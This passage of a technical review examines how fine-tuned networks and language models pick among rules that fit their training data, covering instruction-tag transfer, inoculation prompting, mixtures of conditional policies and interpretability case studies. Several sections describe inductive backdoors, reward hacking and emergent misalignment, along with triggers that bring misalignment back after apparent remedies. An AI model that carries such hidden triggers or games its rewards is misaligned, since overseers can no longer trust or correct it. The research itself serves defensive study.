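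In the two-cue example, a developer might try to make the network learn B by adding B as an extra target. This would fail if A and B always agreed in training, because the network could predict B from A. For the extra target to force the network to encode B, B must sometimes differ from A or contain detail that cannot be inferred from A.

Even then, the network could use one set of hidden units to answer from A and another set to report B. Both losses would be low, and shuffling B would change only the report of B. Only experiments can show whether the main answer comes to depend on B.

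### Training agents to predict explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) report the most relevant experiments in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. The agent moved around a simulated room containing four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. The property that made an object the odd one out changed between episodes, and the objects matched in pairs on the other properties, so the agent had to compare all four.

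During training, some agents also had to predict short explanations. One kind described the colour, texture, shape and position of a nearby object. The other came after the choice and explained the result, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agents did not receive the explanations as inputs, and the loss did not require them to base their choices on what they predicted.

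Another, harder task had four rounds. In the first three, the agent could change one property of an object and see whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a reward. It had to work out which property mattered and use that knowledge in the fourth round. Choosing at random among four objects would be right 25% of the time.

| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
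| Three-dimensional room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experimenting, easier version | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experimenting, harder version | 90.5% | 24.6% |

More supervision does not by itself explain the improvement. In the two-dimensional room, the agents in both columns of the table also had to reconstruct the image they saw. This supplied far more information at every step than a short sentence, but an agent can do it without comparing the objects in the image. Agents trained with reconstruction but no explanations scored only 61.9%, and those trained with explanations did as well without reconstruction as with it.

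Explanations drawn at random from all possible ones did not help either, so the benefit did not come simply from having words to predict. When the explanations fitted the room but ignored the agent's actions, the agent learned the basic task much more slowly and did not learn the experimenting task.

The agents without explanations learned mainly the easier properties. In the two-dimensional room, they solved the task fully when the odd object differed in position and partly when it differed in colour, but they did not learn shape or texture. When only shape and texture were relevant, agents without explanations made some progress on both. This suggests that the easier properties had held back learning about the harder ones, as gradient starvation predicts, although having fewer properties to consider also made the task simpler. When only position and colour were relevant, explanations gave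 no benefit.

The form of the extra supervision also mattered. Explanations did not help as inputs, and using them as both inputs and targets helped less than using them as targets alone, presumably because the agent could copy the input to the output. Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching the properties separately, by having the agent find an object with a named property, such as a red one, in half of the episodes. This barely improved its performance on the odd-one-out task, although they ran this version with only two seeds. Learning to recognise a property in one task was apparently not enough to make the agents compare objects by it in another.

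### Explanations that decide between confounded cues

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether explanations could determine which of several sufficient cues an agent used. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three was enough to identify it. Some agents trained without explanations, and others learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of the properties. In the conflict test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

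| Explanations in training | Property tested | Choices that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Colour | 55.4% |
| None | Shape | 24.2% |
| None | Texture | 15.4% |
| Colour only | Colour | 95.5% |
| Shape only | Shape | 87.5% |
| Texture only | Texture | 86.2% |

The rewards were the same in every case, so the explanations must have caused the shift. Explanations about texture, the property agents otherwise followed least, raised the share of choices that followed texture from 15.4% to 86.2%.

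The explanations could do this because the properties were only partly redundant. The correct object was always unique in all three properties, but its shape did not determine its colour. An agent that encoded only colour could not predict whether the explanation would include the word "triangle" or "square", so it had to encode shape too.

The loss still did not force the agent to choose by shape, since the agent could have used colour to find the odd object and then named that object's shape. It seldom did so, plausibly because predicting the explanations made shape easier to use. In the main odd-one-out task, agents became good at predicting explanations well before they mastered the task itself. If the same happened here, the explanations gave shape, the harder cue, a head start. Like the results with other head starts, this one is also consistent with the shortest-rule explanation.

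The evidence is strong for this task but narrow. Each condition had three seeds, and the explanations followed fixed templates. The agents started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions, so the results may not carry over to current language models, which start with a lot. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Hase and Bansal on language tasks, which found no improvement from using explanations as targets but some from retrieving relevant explanations as inputs. The agents showed the opposite pattern, so neither form is always better.

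### Conditions for extra supervision to change what is learned

Some of the conditions below follow from the definition of the loss or from a proof, while others rest on experiments.

| Effect | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An extra example rules out a rule | The rule gives the wrong answer on it | True by definition |
| The network abandons a shortcut | Examples the shortcut cannot answer have enough weight in the loss | Observed in transformers trained on number sequences |
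| An extra input protects learning from the ordinary input | It accounts for wrong labels but not correct ones | Observed in image classifiers |
| An extra target forces the network to encode a cue | The network cannot predict the target accurately from other cues | Follows from the loss, if the network learns the target |
| An extra target makes the main answer more precise | The two targets are related and the extra one has a low enough weight | Proved for linear networks with noisy labels and a small learning rate |
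| An extra target helps training reach the best solution | The two targets share hidden units | Observed in numerical solutions for small numbers of hidden units |
| An extra target changes which sufficient cue the network uses | The target depends on details of one cue that the others do not reveal | Observed in agents that predicted explanations |

The last condition is not a guarantee, because a network can always compute the extra target separately. A useful test would repeat the experiment with confounded properties, but give the explanations their own hidden layers from the start. If the agents went back to following colour, it would show that explanations work by shaping the layers that the main answer also uses.

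## Language models fine-tuned on data that fits two behaviours

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights and had to learn any rule they used. A large language model begins fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, with abilities it gained from pretraining on a vast amount of text. It may already follow a rule that gets every fine-tuning example right. Small networks often fail to learn a cue they do not need, but a large model might also stop using a cue that it used before fine-tuning.

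### Language tags that never change

Xu, Westover and colleagues tested this in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible...*, mainly on a version of the Qwen language model with 235 billion weights. Each prompt contained an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake, and an instruction to answer in the language named by a tag. In training, the tag and the answers were always in English.

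Both "obey the tag" and "always answer in English" fit these data. The model started with the first rule and already behaved as required on at least 95% of the training prompts. The researchers then changed the tag to Spanish, so that the two rules required different languages. After training, the model often still answered in English. Xu and colleagues call such a change in behaviour "transfer".

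| Tag in training | Tag in the test | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Answers in English |
| Spanish | English | Still obeys the tag |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Still obeys the tag |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Answers in some form of English |

A tag that always says English is redundant, because a model that never uses it gets the same answers right. When the tag varies among English, French and German, the model has to use it. The last row is less clear-cut. The model needed the tag to choose a dialect, but the dialects differ only slightly, and needing the tag for this was not enough to keep the model following a Spanish tag.

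Training on Spanish tags did not make the model answer everything in Spanish. The asymmetry had an exception in a related experiment with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, where transfer did occur, but only when the instruction was written in Spanish.

The same thing happened with instructions unrelated to language. After training on prompts that asked for correct answers to arithmetic problems, the model answered correctly even when told to make a careless mistake.

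### Training methods and damage to other abilities

Xu and colleagues compared four training methods. Two trained the model to imitate answers, either from a different model, usually GPT-4o mini, or from itself, which is called self-distillation. The other two used reinforcement learning with different rewards. All four sometimes caused transfer, but imitating another model did so most often. The Qwen model cannot simply have copied the new behaviour from GPT-4o mini, because GPT-4o mini also obeyed the instructions in the test prompts.

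A model could also ignore a tag because training had damaged the model. At first, the team counted a case as transfer only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A reader objected that training a model to imitate text from another source tends to weaken its general ability to follow instructions, and that ignoring the tag might be one symptom. MMLU would not reveal such damage, since its questions need only very short answers.

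The researchers responded with a stricter criterion that also required the model to keep more than 90% of its performance on difficult competition problems and on a test of following instructions. Their main conclusions held, and self-distillation compared better with the other methods than before because it reduced the model's performance less.

The stricter criterion still permits a loss of up to 10%. The contrast between sets of tags is better evidence against general damage, because general damage should also have affected a model trained on English, French and German tags. Transfer still occurred when unrelated instruction-following examples made up 90% of the training data. In most cases, the model needed fewer of the original examples for transfer to occur with this mixture.

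### Sensitivity to wording, size and learning rate

Transfer was most common when the prompt stated a condition and a flag decided which instruction applied. For example, the prompt might tell the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year is 2025 and like an academic otherwise. After training only on prompts where the year was 2025, the model still wrote like a child when the year was 2026. Transfer was much rarer when the team removed the condition and asked directly for one style or the other.

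Other differences are harder to explain. A model trained on requests to mention plants kept mentioning plants when asked to mention animals, but one trained on requests to mention elephants switched to cats when asked. Larger Qwen models were more prone to transfer than smaller ones, although the researchers had expected large models to retain their initial behaviour more firmly.

The learning rate also mattered. In some settings the same team tested earlier, a high learning rate caused transfer, while a rate N times lower (N ranged from 6 to 30) did not, even after at least 6N times as many steps.

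### Why a model might lose an instruction it does not need

Xu and colleagues considered whether regularisation removes the part of the model that reads the tag, and illustrated the idea with linear regression. As a two-weight example, suppose the score for answering in English is b + w × t, where t is +1 for an English tag and −1 for a Spanish one. The model answers in English if the score is positive and in Spanish if it is negative. In training, t is always +1, so the loss depends only on b + w.

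| Stage | b | w | Score with English tag | Score with Spanish tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| After gradient descent on the loss alone | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | −3 |
| After weight decay on both weights, with b + w held at 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| After weight decay on w only, with b + w held at 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Without weight decay, each training step changes b and w equally, so the score for a Spanish tag stays the same and the model keeps following the tag. With weight decay on both weights, the model ends up choosing a language at random for that tag. It learns "always English" only if weight decay applies to w but not to b.

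The researchers raise a problem with this explanation. Regularisation should also weaken a large model's many other abilities that aren't needed for a narrow dataset, yet most of them survived. The learning-rate results are a second problem. The total shrinkage from standard weight decay depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which was at least six times larger in the slow runs, so those runs should have lost the instruction more thoroughly. The implicit penalty that Arditi and colleagues studied fits better because it grows with the learning rate, although their theory covers only linear networks.

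A second possible explanation is that ignoring the tag improves the model's answers in training, for instance by removing a small risk of misreading it. This cannot explain transfer under self-distillation, where the model imitates its own answers and has almost nothing to improve. The researchers also found no strong relationship between the shape of the loss curve and transfer.

Their third idea is that training favours whatever "saves work". A model that always answers in English doesn't need to use the tag, but if it must use the tag for French and German, using it for Spanish too would add little work. This matches the table of tags well, but nobody has specified how to measure work in advance. Xu and colleagues suspect that no short theory will predict every case, because small changes of wording matter so much.

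### Narrow and broad versions of the same lesson

Fine-tuning data can also fit both a narrow behaviour and a broad one. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 208 examples of naming bird species with 19th-century terms. The model then often behaved as though it were living in the 19th century. When asked how many states the US has, for example, it answered 38. Being old-fashioned only about birds would also have fit the training data.

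Betley and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms:

probability of a behaviour given the data ∝ probability of the data given the behaviour × prior probability of the behaviour

Both behaviours make the bird names equally likely, so which one the model learns depends on the prior. One possible source of the prior is the size of the weight changes each behaviour requires. An earlier study of harmful medical advice found that narrow versions of a behaviour needed larger weights than broad versions that fitted the data equally well. This is the shortest-rule explanation with simplicity measured by weight size.

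It is unclear why the broad behaviour needs smaller weights than the narrow one. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining texts contain many speakers from the 19th century, but none who are old-fashioned only when they name birds. The broad behaviour would then take little to describe because the model has already learned most of it. They offer this explanation after the fact and don't claim they could predict such results.

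Chance still affects the result. In another of their experiments, strings of digits indicated which US president the model should imitate, and the test used presidents absent from training. Runs with some random seeds reached perfect accuracy, while others failed. In the successful runs, accuracy jumped with no matching change in the training loss.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives more reason to think that generalization can be predicted. It compares how often a fine-tuned model shows a behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice, in the domain it was trained on and in a different one. When the percentages are converted to positions on a normal curve, the two rates fall close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.97. For a given pair of domains, much the same line holds across model families, sizes and training settings.

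Even with the same data, how widely a behaviour spreads depends on which layers training can change. The slope was 0.63 when only the bottom three layers could change and 0.37 when only the top three could. If both lines passed through 50% in both domains, a rise from 50% to 84% in the training domain would go with a rise to about 74% elsewhere when the bottom layers were trained, and to about 64% when the top layers were. This linear relationship is compatible with the suspicion of Xu and colleagues, because it describes how far a behaviour spreads between two domains once someone has measured that pair. It does not explain why plants and elephants should differ.

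### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use a related effect to limit what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capitals. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on ordinary questions. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it still often used Spanish but not capitals.

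In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on it without an added instruction later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half of the training data included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model later answered reliably in French.

The more serious application is to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this in three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

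Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish by default and a 95% chance when told to. If the loss depended only on this choice, the learning signal would be one minus the probability of answering in Spanish. It would be 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about 20 times weaker.

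The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so a general habit of speaking Spanish would add little to training accuracy. The effect resembles gradient starvation. It also resembles how Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used an extra input to account for wrong labels. Tan and colleagues do not describe the effect as a case of a redundant signal, but the comparison follows closely from their explanation.

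Two further results support this account. The researchers first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then found that "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that how strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training helps to predict how much it will limit that trait. In some cases the prompt brought out more of the trait than the training answers contained. On this account, training should then push the trait below its starting level.

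### When the training instruction spreads instead

Inoculation seems to conflict with the language-tag experiments. In both, the training prompt contains an instruction to show a behaviour, and the answers show it. Inoculation depends on the model continuing to show the behaviour only when instructed, but the model with the English tag began to show it whether or not it was instructed to.

The difference is partly in the comparison. Tan and colleagues compare the inoculated model with one trained on the same Spanish answers without an instruction, so inoculation succeeds if the model answers in Spanish less often than that one does. They also test with a neutral prompt, which the original model answered in English by default. In the tag experiment, the model had no new habit to learn, and the test prompt included an explicit instruction to do the opposite.

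Xu and colleagues tested inoculation against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) by training a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on 1,073 examples of it. Instructing the model to hack during training substantially reduced hacking afterwards, but using a string of gibberish instead did not. When they expressed the instruction as a flag, with 0 for hacking and 1 for following the user's intentions, the result was at least as bad as with no inoculation. Inoculation with the flag did work when they deleted or rephrased the flag text in the test prompt.

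This suggests that inoculation can fail when training and test prompts differ by only a character or two. The model may then treat the two prompts as the same and repeat the behaviour it learned in training.

### Behaviour tied to the wording of the prompt

Removing the instruction at test time takes away the request for the unwanted behaviour and also makes the prompt unlike those in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes an objection by Riché and Warncke, two of Tan's coauthors, that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including traits it doesn't mention. Some of inoculation's apparent success would then come from the change of prompt.

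Riché and Warncke tested this in seven set-ups. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. For example, when training answers were both French and playful, an instruction to be playful suppressed the French as well as the playfulness. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings usually restored much of the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also brought back some of the unwanted one. They conclude that the wording explains part of the effect, and that how much it explains varies between set-ups. They ran one seed per condition.

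The control prompts used by Tan and colleagues show that wording cannot be the whole explanation. One placebo closely resembled an effective prompt about insecure code but did not mention errors. Like the effective prompt, it was used throughout training and removed for testing, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment. However, Riché and Warncke found that some irrelevant prompts did reduce emergent misalignment in weaker models.

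If a behaviour depends on the prompt, the right prompt can bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) studied inoculation, diluting the harmful data with harmless data, and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. All three remedies could seem to work in standard tests but leave the model broadly misaligned when its context contained certain triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that even prompts that negate the inoculation, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", can act as triggers.

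A possible remedy is the adapter in that paper's title, a small set of extra weights that supplies the unwanted trait during training in place of a prompt. It produced substantially fewer unexpected triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) changes the data instead. In one version, examples that show the unwanted trait come with an inoculation prompt containing a password, and clean examples come with incorrect passwords. These clean examples are discriminating examples because they contradict the rule "show the trait whenever the prompt looks like this".

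### Models as mixtures of conditional policies

Inoculated models and models that ignore tags both raise the question of whether fine-tuning changes a behaviour itself or only when it appears. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies the second possibility. A policy is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy varies with the kind of prompt. If a model is a mixture of such policies, training may change how often it uses each one without changing the policies themselves.

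The researchers built a model of this kind from Gemma 3, a language model with one billion weights. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question labelled A or B, and the two kinds of question differed only in their label. They trained the model to imitate two characters in equal proportion. Alice answers A-labelled questions correctly and refuses B-labelled ones, and Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which character the model was imitating. They then used reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers.

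| Stage | Replies as Alice | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | About 50% | 40% | 40% |
| After reinforcement learning on A | Nearly 100% | 63% | 0% |

The original Gemma model scored 65.1%, so the final model had kept nearly all its ability to answer the questions. It scored zero on B because it had become Alice, who refuses them. When trained on B, the model became Bob and scored zero on A.

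The researchers also analysed an idealised mixture in which the policies stay fixed and only their shares change. Let p be a policy's share, r its average reward in training and R the average reward of the whole mixture. Under gradient ascent, two policies i and j change relative to each other according to

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i(r_i − R) − p_j(r_j − R)

Policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If i and j both earn the highest reward r, the right-hand side becomes (p_i − p_j)(r − R). This is positive when i is more common, so the more common of the two extends its lead while worse policies remain. If every policy earns the same reward, nothing changes.

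Another experiment shows this lead growing. Each prompt included a year, and the imitation data mixed three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the data. The researchers then trained the model on questions from 2025, which the second and third policies answer equally well. The second policy rose to 81% of replies, leaving at most 19% for the third, so a lead of about three to one became at least four to one. Training on 2026 questions then raised the third policy to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because no policy in the data answered them.

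These results come from models built as mixtures, a setup the researchers describe as artificial, and do not show that ordinary language models are mixtures. The researchers repeated the two-policy experiment with larger models, with different kinds of question in place of labels, and with policies that reasoned in English or Chinese instead of giving a name. Performance on the untrained kind of prompt fell each time, but they found it hard to combine these more realistic features.

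### Results that simplicity alone does not predict

The year experiment is the clearest case in which simplicity does not determine which rule the model learns. "Answer up to 2025" and "answer up to 2026" are equally short rules, and both earn full reward on questions from 2025. The model ended up following the rule that had the larger share at the start of training.

A preference for simple rules explains the language-tag results better, but the explanation depends on how one measures a rule's length. If each rule has a fixed length, "always English" is shorter than "obey the tag", so the preference predicts transfer. But "always Spanish" is just as short, and training on Spanish tags did not produce it. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen saw far more English than Spanish in pretraining, though they find this explanation unsatisfying.

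Marty and colleagues' learner-relative measure of length could explain the asymmetry between English and Spanish, but it also implies that a model that already obeys the tag should keep doing so, because obedience needs no new information and is therefore the shortest rule. Gradient starvation also has trouble explaining the loss of obedience, because a shortage of error would not make a network drop a cue it already uses.

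The mixture account doesn't fully explain the tags either. "Obey the tag" and "always English" earn the same reward on English-tagged prompts, so their shares should stay fixed. If some worse policies were also present, "obey the tag" should extend its lead, since it was more common at the start. Transfer instead favoured "always English". The mismatch may come from the theorem's assumptions, since it assumes fixed policies and smooth training by reinforcement, while transfer was most common when the model imitated another model.

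*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* finds that how models generalise swings back and forth during pretraining, even as the loss steadily falls. This complicates every explanation based on the starting model, because if a model's starting tendencies depend on when pretraining stopped, two models with similar scores could respond differently to the same fine-tuning. The paper also disputes the belief that simpler solutions always generalise better, which is a different claim from saying that training favours them.

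Researchers could use the method of Barzdukas and colleagues to separate these influences. They could build a model that obeys the language tag in a known share of its replies and answers in English regardless of the tag in the rest, then fine-tune it on English tags alone. If the shares stayed fixed at every starting point, the mixture account would be enough. If the model shifted towards "always English" even from a small initial share, and towards "always Spanish" in the same experiment with Spanish in place of English, that would be evidence that it prefers the simpler rule regardless of how common that rule was at the start.

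## What a network's behaviour can show about its internal reasoning

People often infer how a network reasons from the answers it gives. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rule R gives the right answer on every training example.
2. The network also gives the right answers on those examples, and on new ones from the same source.
3. The network therefore reasons by applying R.

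A network can give the same answers as a rule without following that rule. If cues A and B always agree, a network that follows B gives the same answers as one that follows A. Matching answers therefore show that a network follows A only if no other rule gives the same answers, and this condition fails when the data are underspecified.

The conclusion also combines the claim that the network's answers would match R's on other inputs with the claim that the network reaches them by R's steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate these claims. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. For example, a pupil who has memorised the multiplication table and one who adds 7 six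 times both answer 42 to "6 × 7". Explaining their answers by repeated addition is behaviourally faithful to both pupils but explanatorily faithful only to the one who adds.

### Assuming that the network learned the simpler rule

One could repair the argument by adding that networks prefer simple rules, so the network must have learned the simplest rule that fits. The two-group study can be used to test this claim numerically, because its 10,000 networks trained only on pairs for which S4 and A4×Z2 give the same answer.

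| What the network learned | Networks | Share of those that learned either group | Share of all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 650 | 93% | 6.5% |
| A4×Z2 | 50 | 7% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 9,300 | – | 93% |

Suppose an observer predicts that every network that fits the training data learned S4. The prediction is right for 650 of the 10,000 networks, or 6.5%. It would be right 93% of the time if the observer could first discard the 9,300 networks that learned neither group. But identifying those networks requires testing on pairs where the groups disagree, and that test also shows which group each remaining network learned.

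The preference for S4 is real, but it only compares two candidates. The probability that a network learned S4 is the probability that it learned either group (7%) multiplied by the probability that it learned S4, given that it learned one of the two (93%). Evidence about simplicity can raise the second probability without affecting the first.

The observer would also have to know in advance which group is simpler. The measure based on matrix sizes ranks A4×Z2 as simpler, so an observer who relied on it would have been right about only 50 networks.

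Many of the 9,300 networks may have learned even simpler rules, as the researchers suspect some did. That would be consistent with the claim that networks prefer simple rules, but it would not help anyone infer what a particular network learned, because nobody has identified those simpler rules.

The 6.5% figure is specific to this task. In the experiment on English questions, many more networks learned one of the two expected rules. The general problem is that the repair requires a complete list of candidate rules, and a perfect training score doesn't show whether the list is complete.

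### A rule that nobody had listed

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* gives a clearer example of researchers not listing every rule a network might learn. The researchers trained 270 transformers to judge strings of brackets and expected each to learn either the counting rule or the nesting rule. On strings where these rules give different answers, some networks followed a third rule, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket.

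This third rule does not fit the training data, because it would wrongly accept half of the malformed strings. Yet all 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on data like their training data, and those that used this rule applied it only to unfamiliar strings. Those networks all had one layer and had trained without weight decay. The researchers suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, before the networks had learned to override it. A list of every rule that fits the training data would therefore not have included it.

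Weight decay made the networks' behaviour more uniform, shifting those with two layers towards the nesting rule and those with one or three layers towards the counting rule. Knowing that regularisation favours simple rules would not have been enough to predict which rule to expect.

### What each kind of evidence excludes

Evidence about how a network reaches its answers comes mainly from training accuracy, conflict tests, decoding and interventions on activations, such as deleting information from them or copying in activations from another input.

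| Evidence | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High training accuracy | Rules that often fail on the training data, unless the network memorised the exceptions | Every other rule that fits |
| Answers in a conflict test | Rules that predict different answers on the tested inputs | Rules that agree on those inputs, and the steps behind the answers |
| A probe that decodes a cue better than it does from an untrained network | That training added no readable information about the cue | Whether the network uses the information |
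| An intervention that changes the output | That the altered activations have no effect on the output | Which other parts matter, and what happens on other inputs |

Training accuracy is the weakest evidence of how a network reasons because every rule that fits the training data predicts the same accuracy. Decoding is more informative, but it shows only what information is available. Conflict tests are better evidence of which rule a network follows because they examine its answers directly. Interventions are the strongest evidence because only they test claims about the steps between input and answer.

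This ranking assumes that researchers apply the interventions to informative inputs. In the bracket study, they made the transformers attend equally to all earlier symbols, replacing the attention patterns that normally determine how much the networks draw on each one. This had large effects on strings where the counting and nesting rules disagree, but lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average. A researcher who intervened only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24).

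The researchers suggest that the networks had backup routes, of the kind Barez and colleagues warn about, that worked on familiar strings but failed on others.

Internal evidence can also predict behaviour without showing what causes it. In some networks, attention patterns tracked how deeply each bracket was nested, even on familiar strings, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But removing the attention patterns from networks with the most common form of this tracking made them follow the rule more consistently. This suggests that the networks did not depend on the tracking, though the researchers could not measure its effect alone because they removed all the attention patterns at once.

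### Two procedures for the same addition

Even a complete record of a network's answers may not reveal its procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. There are only 3,481 possible pairs, so one can check every answer. The researchers described two procedures among networks that answered every pair correctly.

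Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The "clock" procedure adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 1 o'clock is at 30 degrees and 3 o'clock is at 90, so the sum is 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply values from the two inputs, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The "pizza" procedure adds two numbers on a clock face by finding the point halfway between them and using its direction from the centre. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 2, and doubling 2 gives 4. For 6 and 10, the midpoint lies in the direction of 8, and doubling 8 gives 16, which is also 4 o'clock. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, in this case those at 2 and 8. The procedure needs absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

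The network gives each possible answer c a score and chooses the highest. If w is the angle by which adding 1 moves a number around the circle, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart. The table gives the correct answer's scores for three pairs that add up to 4 on a 12-hour face.

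| Pair | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 5 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza procedure fails on 11 and 5 because they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but the score for the correct answer still falls as low as 2.7% of its maximum. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

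The complete networks' answers could not distinguish the two procedures, but other measurements could. In the pizza network, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. A small change to either number's representation also had almost the same effect on the scores, because the procedure uses only the sum of the two representations. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects were, on a scale with a maximum of 100%, and found 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.

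The procedure a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much attention could depend on the input. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use the pizza procedure, and those with freely varying attention tended to use the clock. Wider networks needed more freely varying attention before they tended to use the clock.

Many networks appeared to use neither procedure. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Assuming that every accurate network used either the clock or the pizza would be the same mistake as assuming that every network in the two-group study had learned one of the groups.

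### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed the distinction in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They downloaded the published clock and pizza networks and reanalysed them, grouping the hidden units that used the same circle and studying each group as a whole.

In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the filled disc expected from the pizza procedure. The researchers concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock procedure, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally.

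Their argument starts from an earlier finding that the input to each first-layer unit is close to

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers on the circle, and φ and ψ are fixed for each unit. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the group's inputs depend only on the sum of the two points, which gives the pizza's disc. If they vary independently, the group keeps the two positions separate, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers proved that under these assumptions the group cannot produce the clock's circle, where a pair's position depends only on its sum.

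Measurements across hundreds of networks supported the assumptions. In networks with fixed or learned attention, φ and ψ were usually nearly equal, and the two designs were almost indistinguishable. A simpler design that received the two numbers' representations side by side produced the torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus, so they regard all these networks as one family.

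*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also classes the two procedures together at a more abstract level. Each group of units narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals. For example, a group whose activity repeats 15 times over the 59 numbers responds strongly to about every fourth number. Groups with different intervals favour different candidates, and together they single out one answer. This resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders after several divisions.

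Some of the disagreement is about what counts as one algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. Researchers can also describe an algorithm in more or less detail. "Combine several sets of candidates" may describe both networks even if "add the angles" describes neither. The published networks still differ measurably in how their scores depend on the distance between the numbers, so the question is whether that difference is large enough to count as a different procedure.

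Researchers could not have settled the dispute from the networks' answers. Even with every possible input and complete access to the weights, they still disagreed more than two years later about the procedure the networks used.

### One function with different internal representations

The clock and pizza networks produce different raw scores, so an observer who could see the scores would have some evidence about the procedure. Linear networks don't provide even that evidence, because one layer can change the input and the next can undo the change without affecting the output, as in Arditi and colleagues' study.

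Suppose two networks each take a pair of numbers and return it unchanged. One also keeps the pair unchanged in its hidden layer. The other's hidden layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, and its output layer reverses the scaling.

| Input | Hidden layer of first network | Hidden layer of second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
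| Q = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
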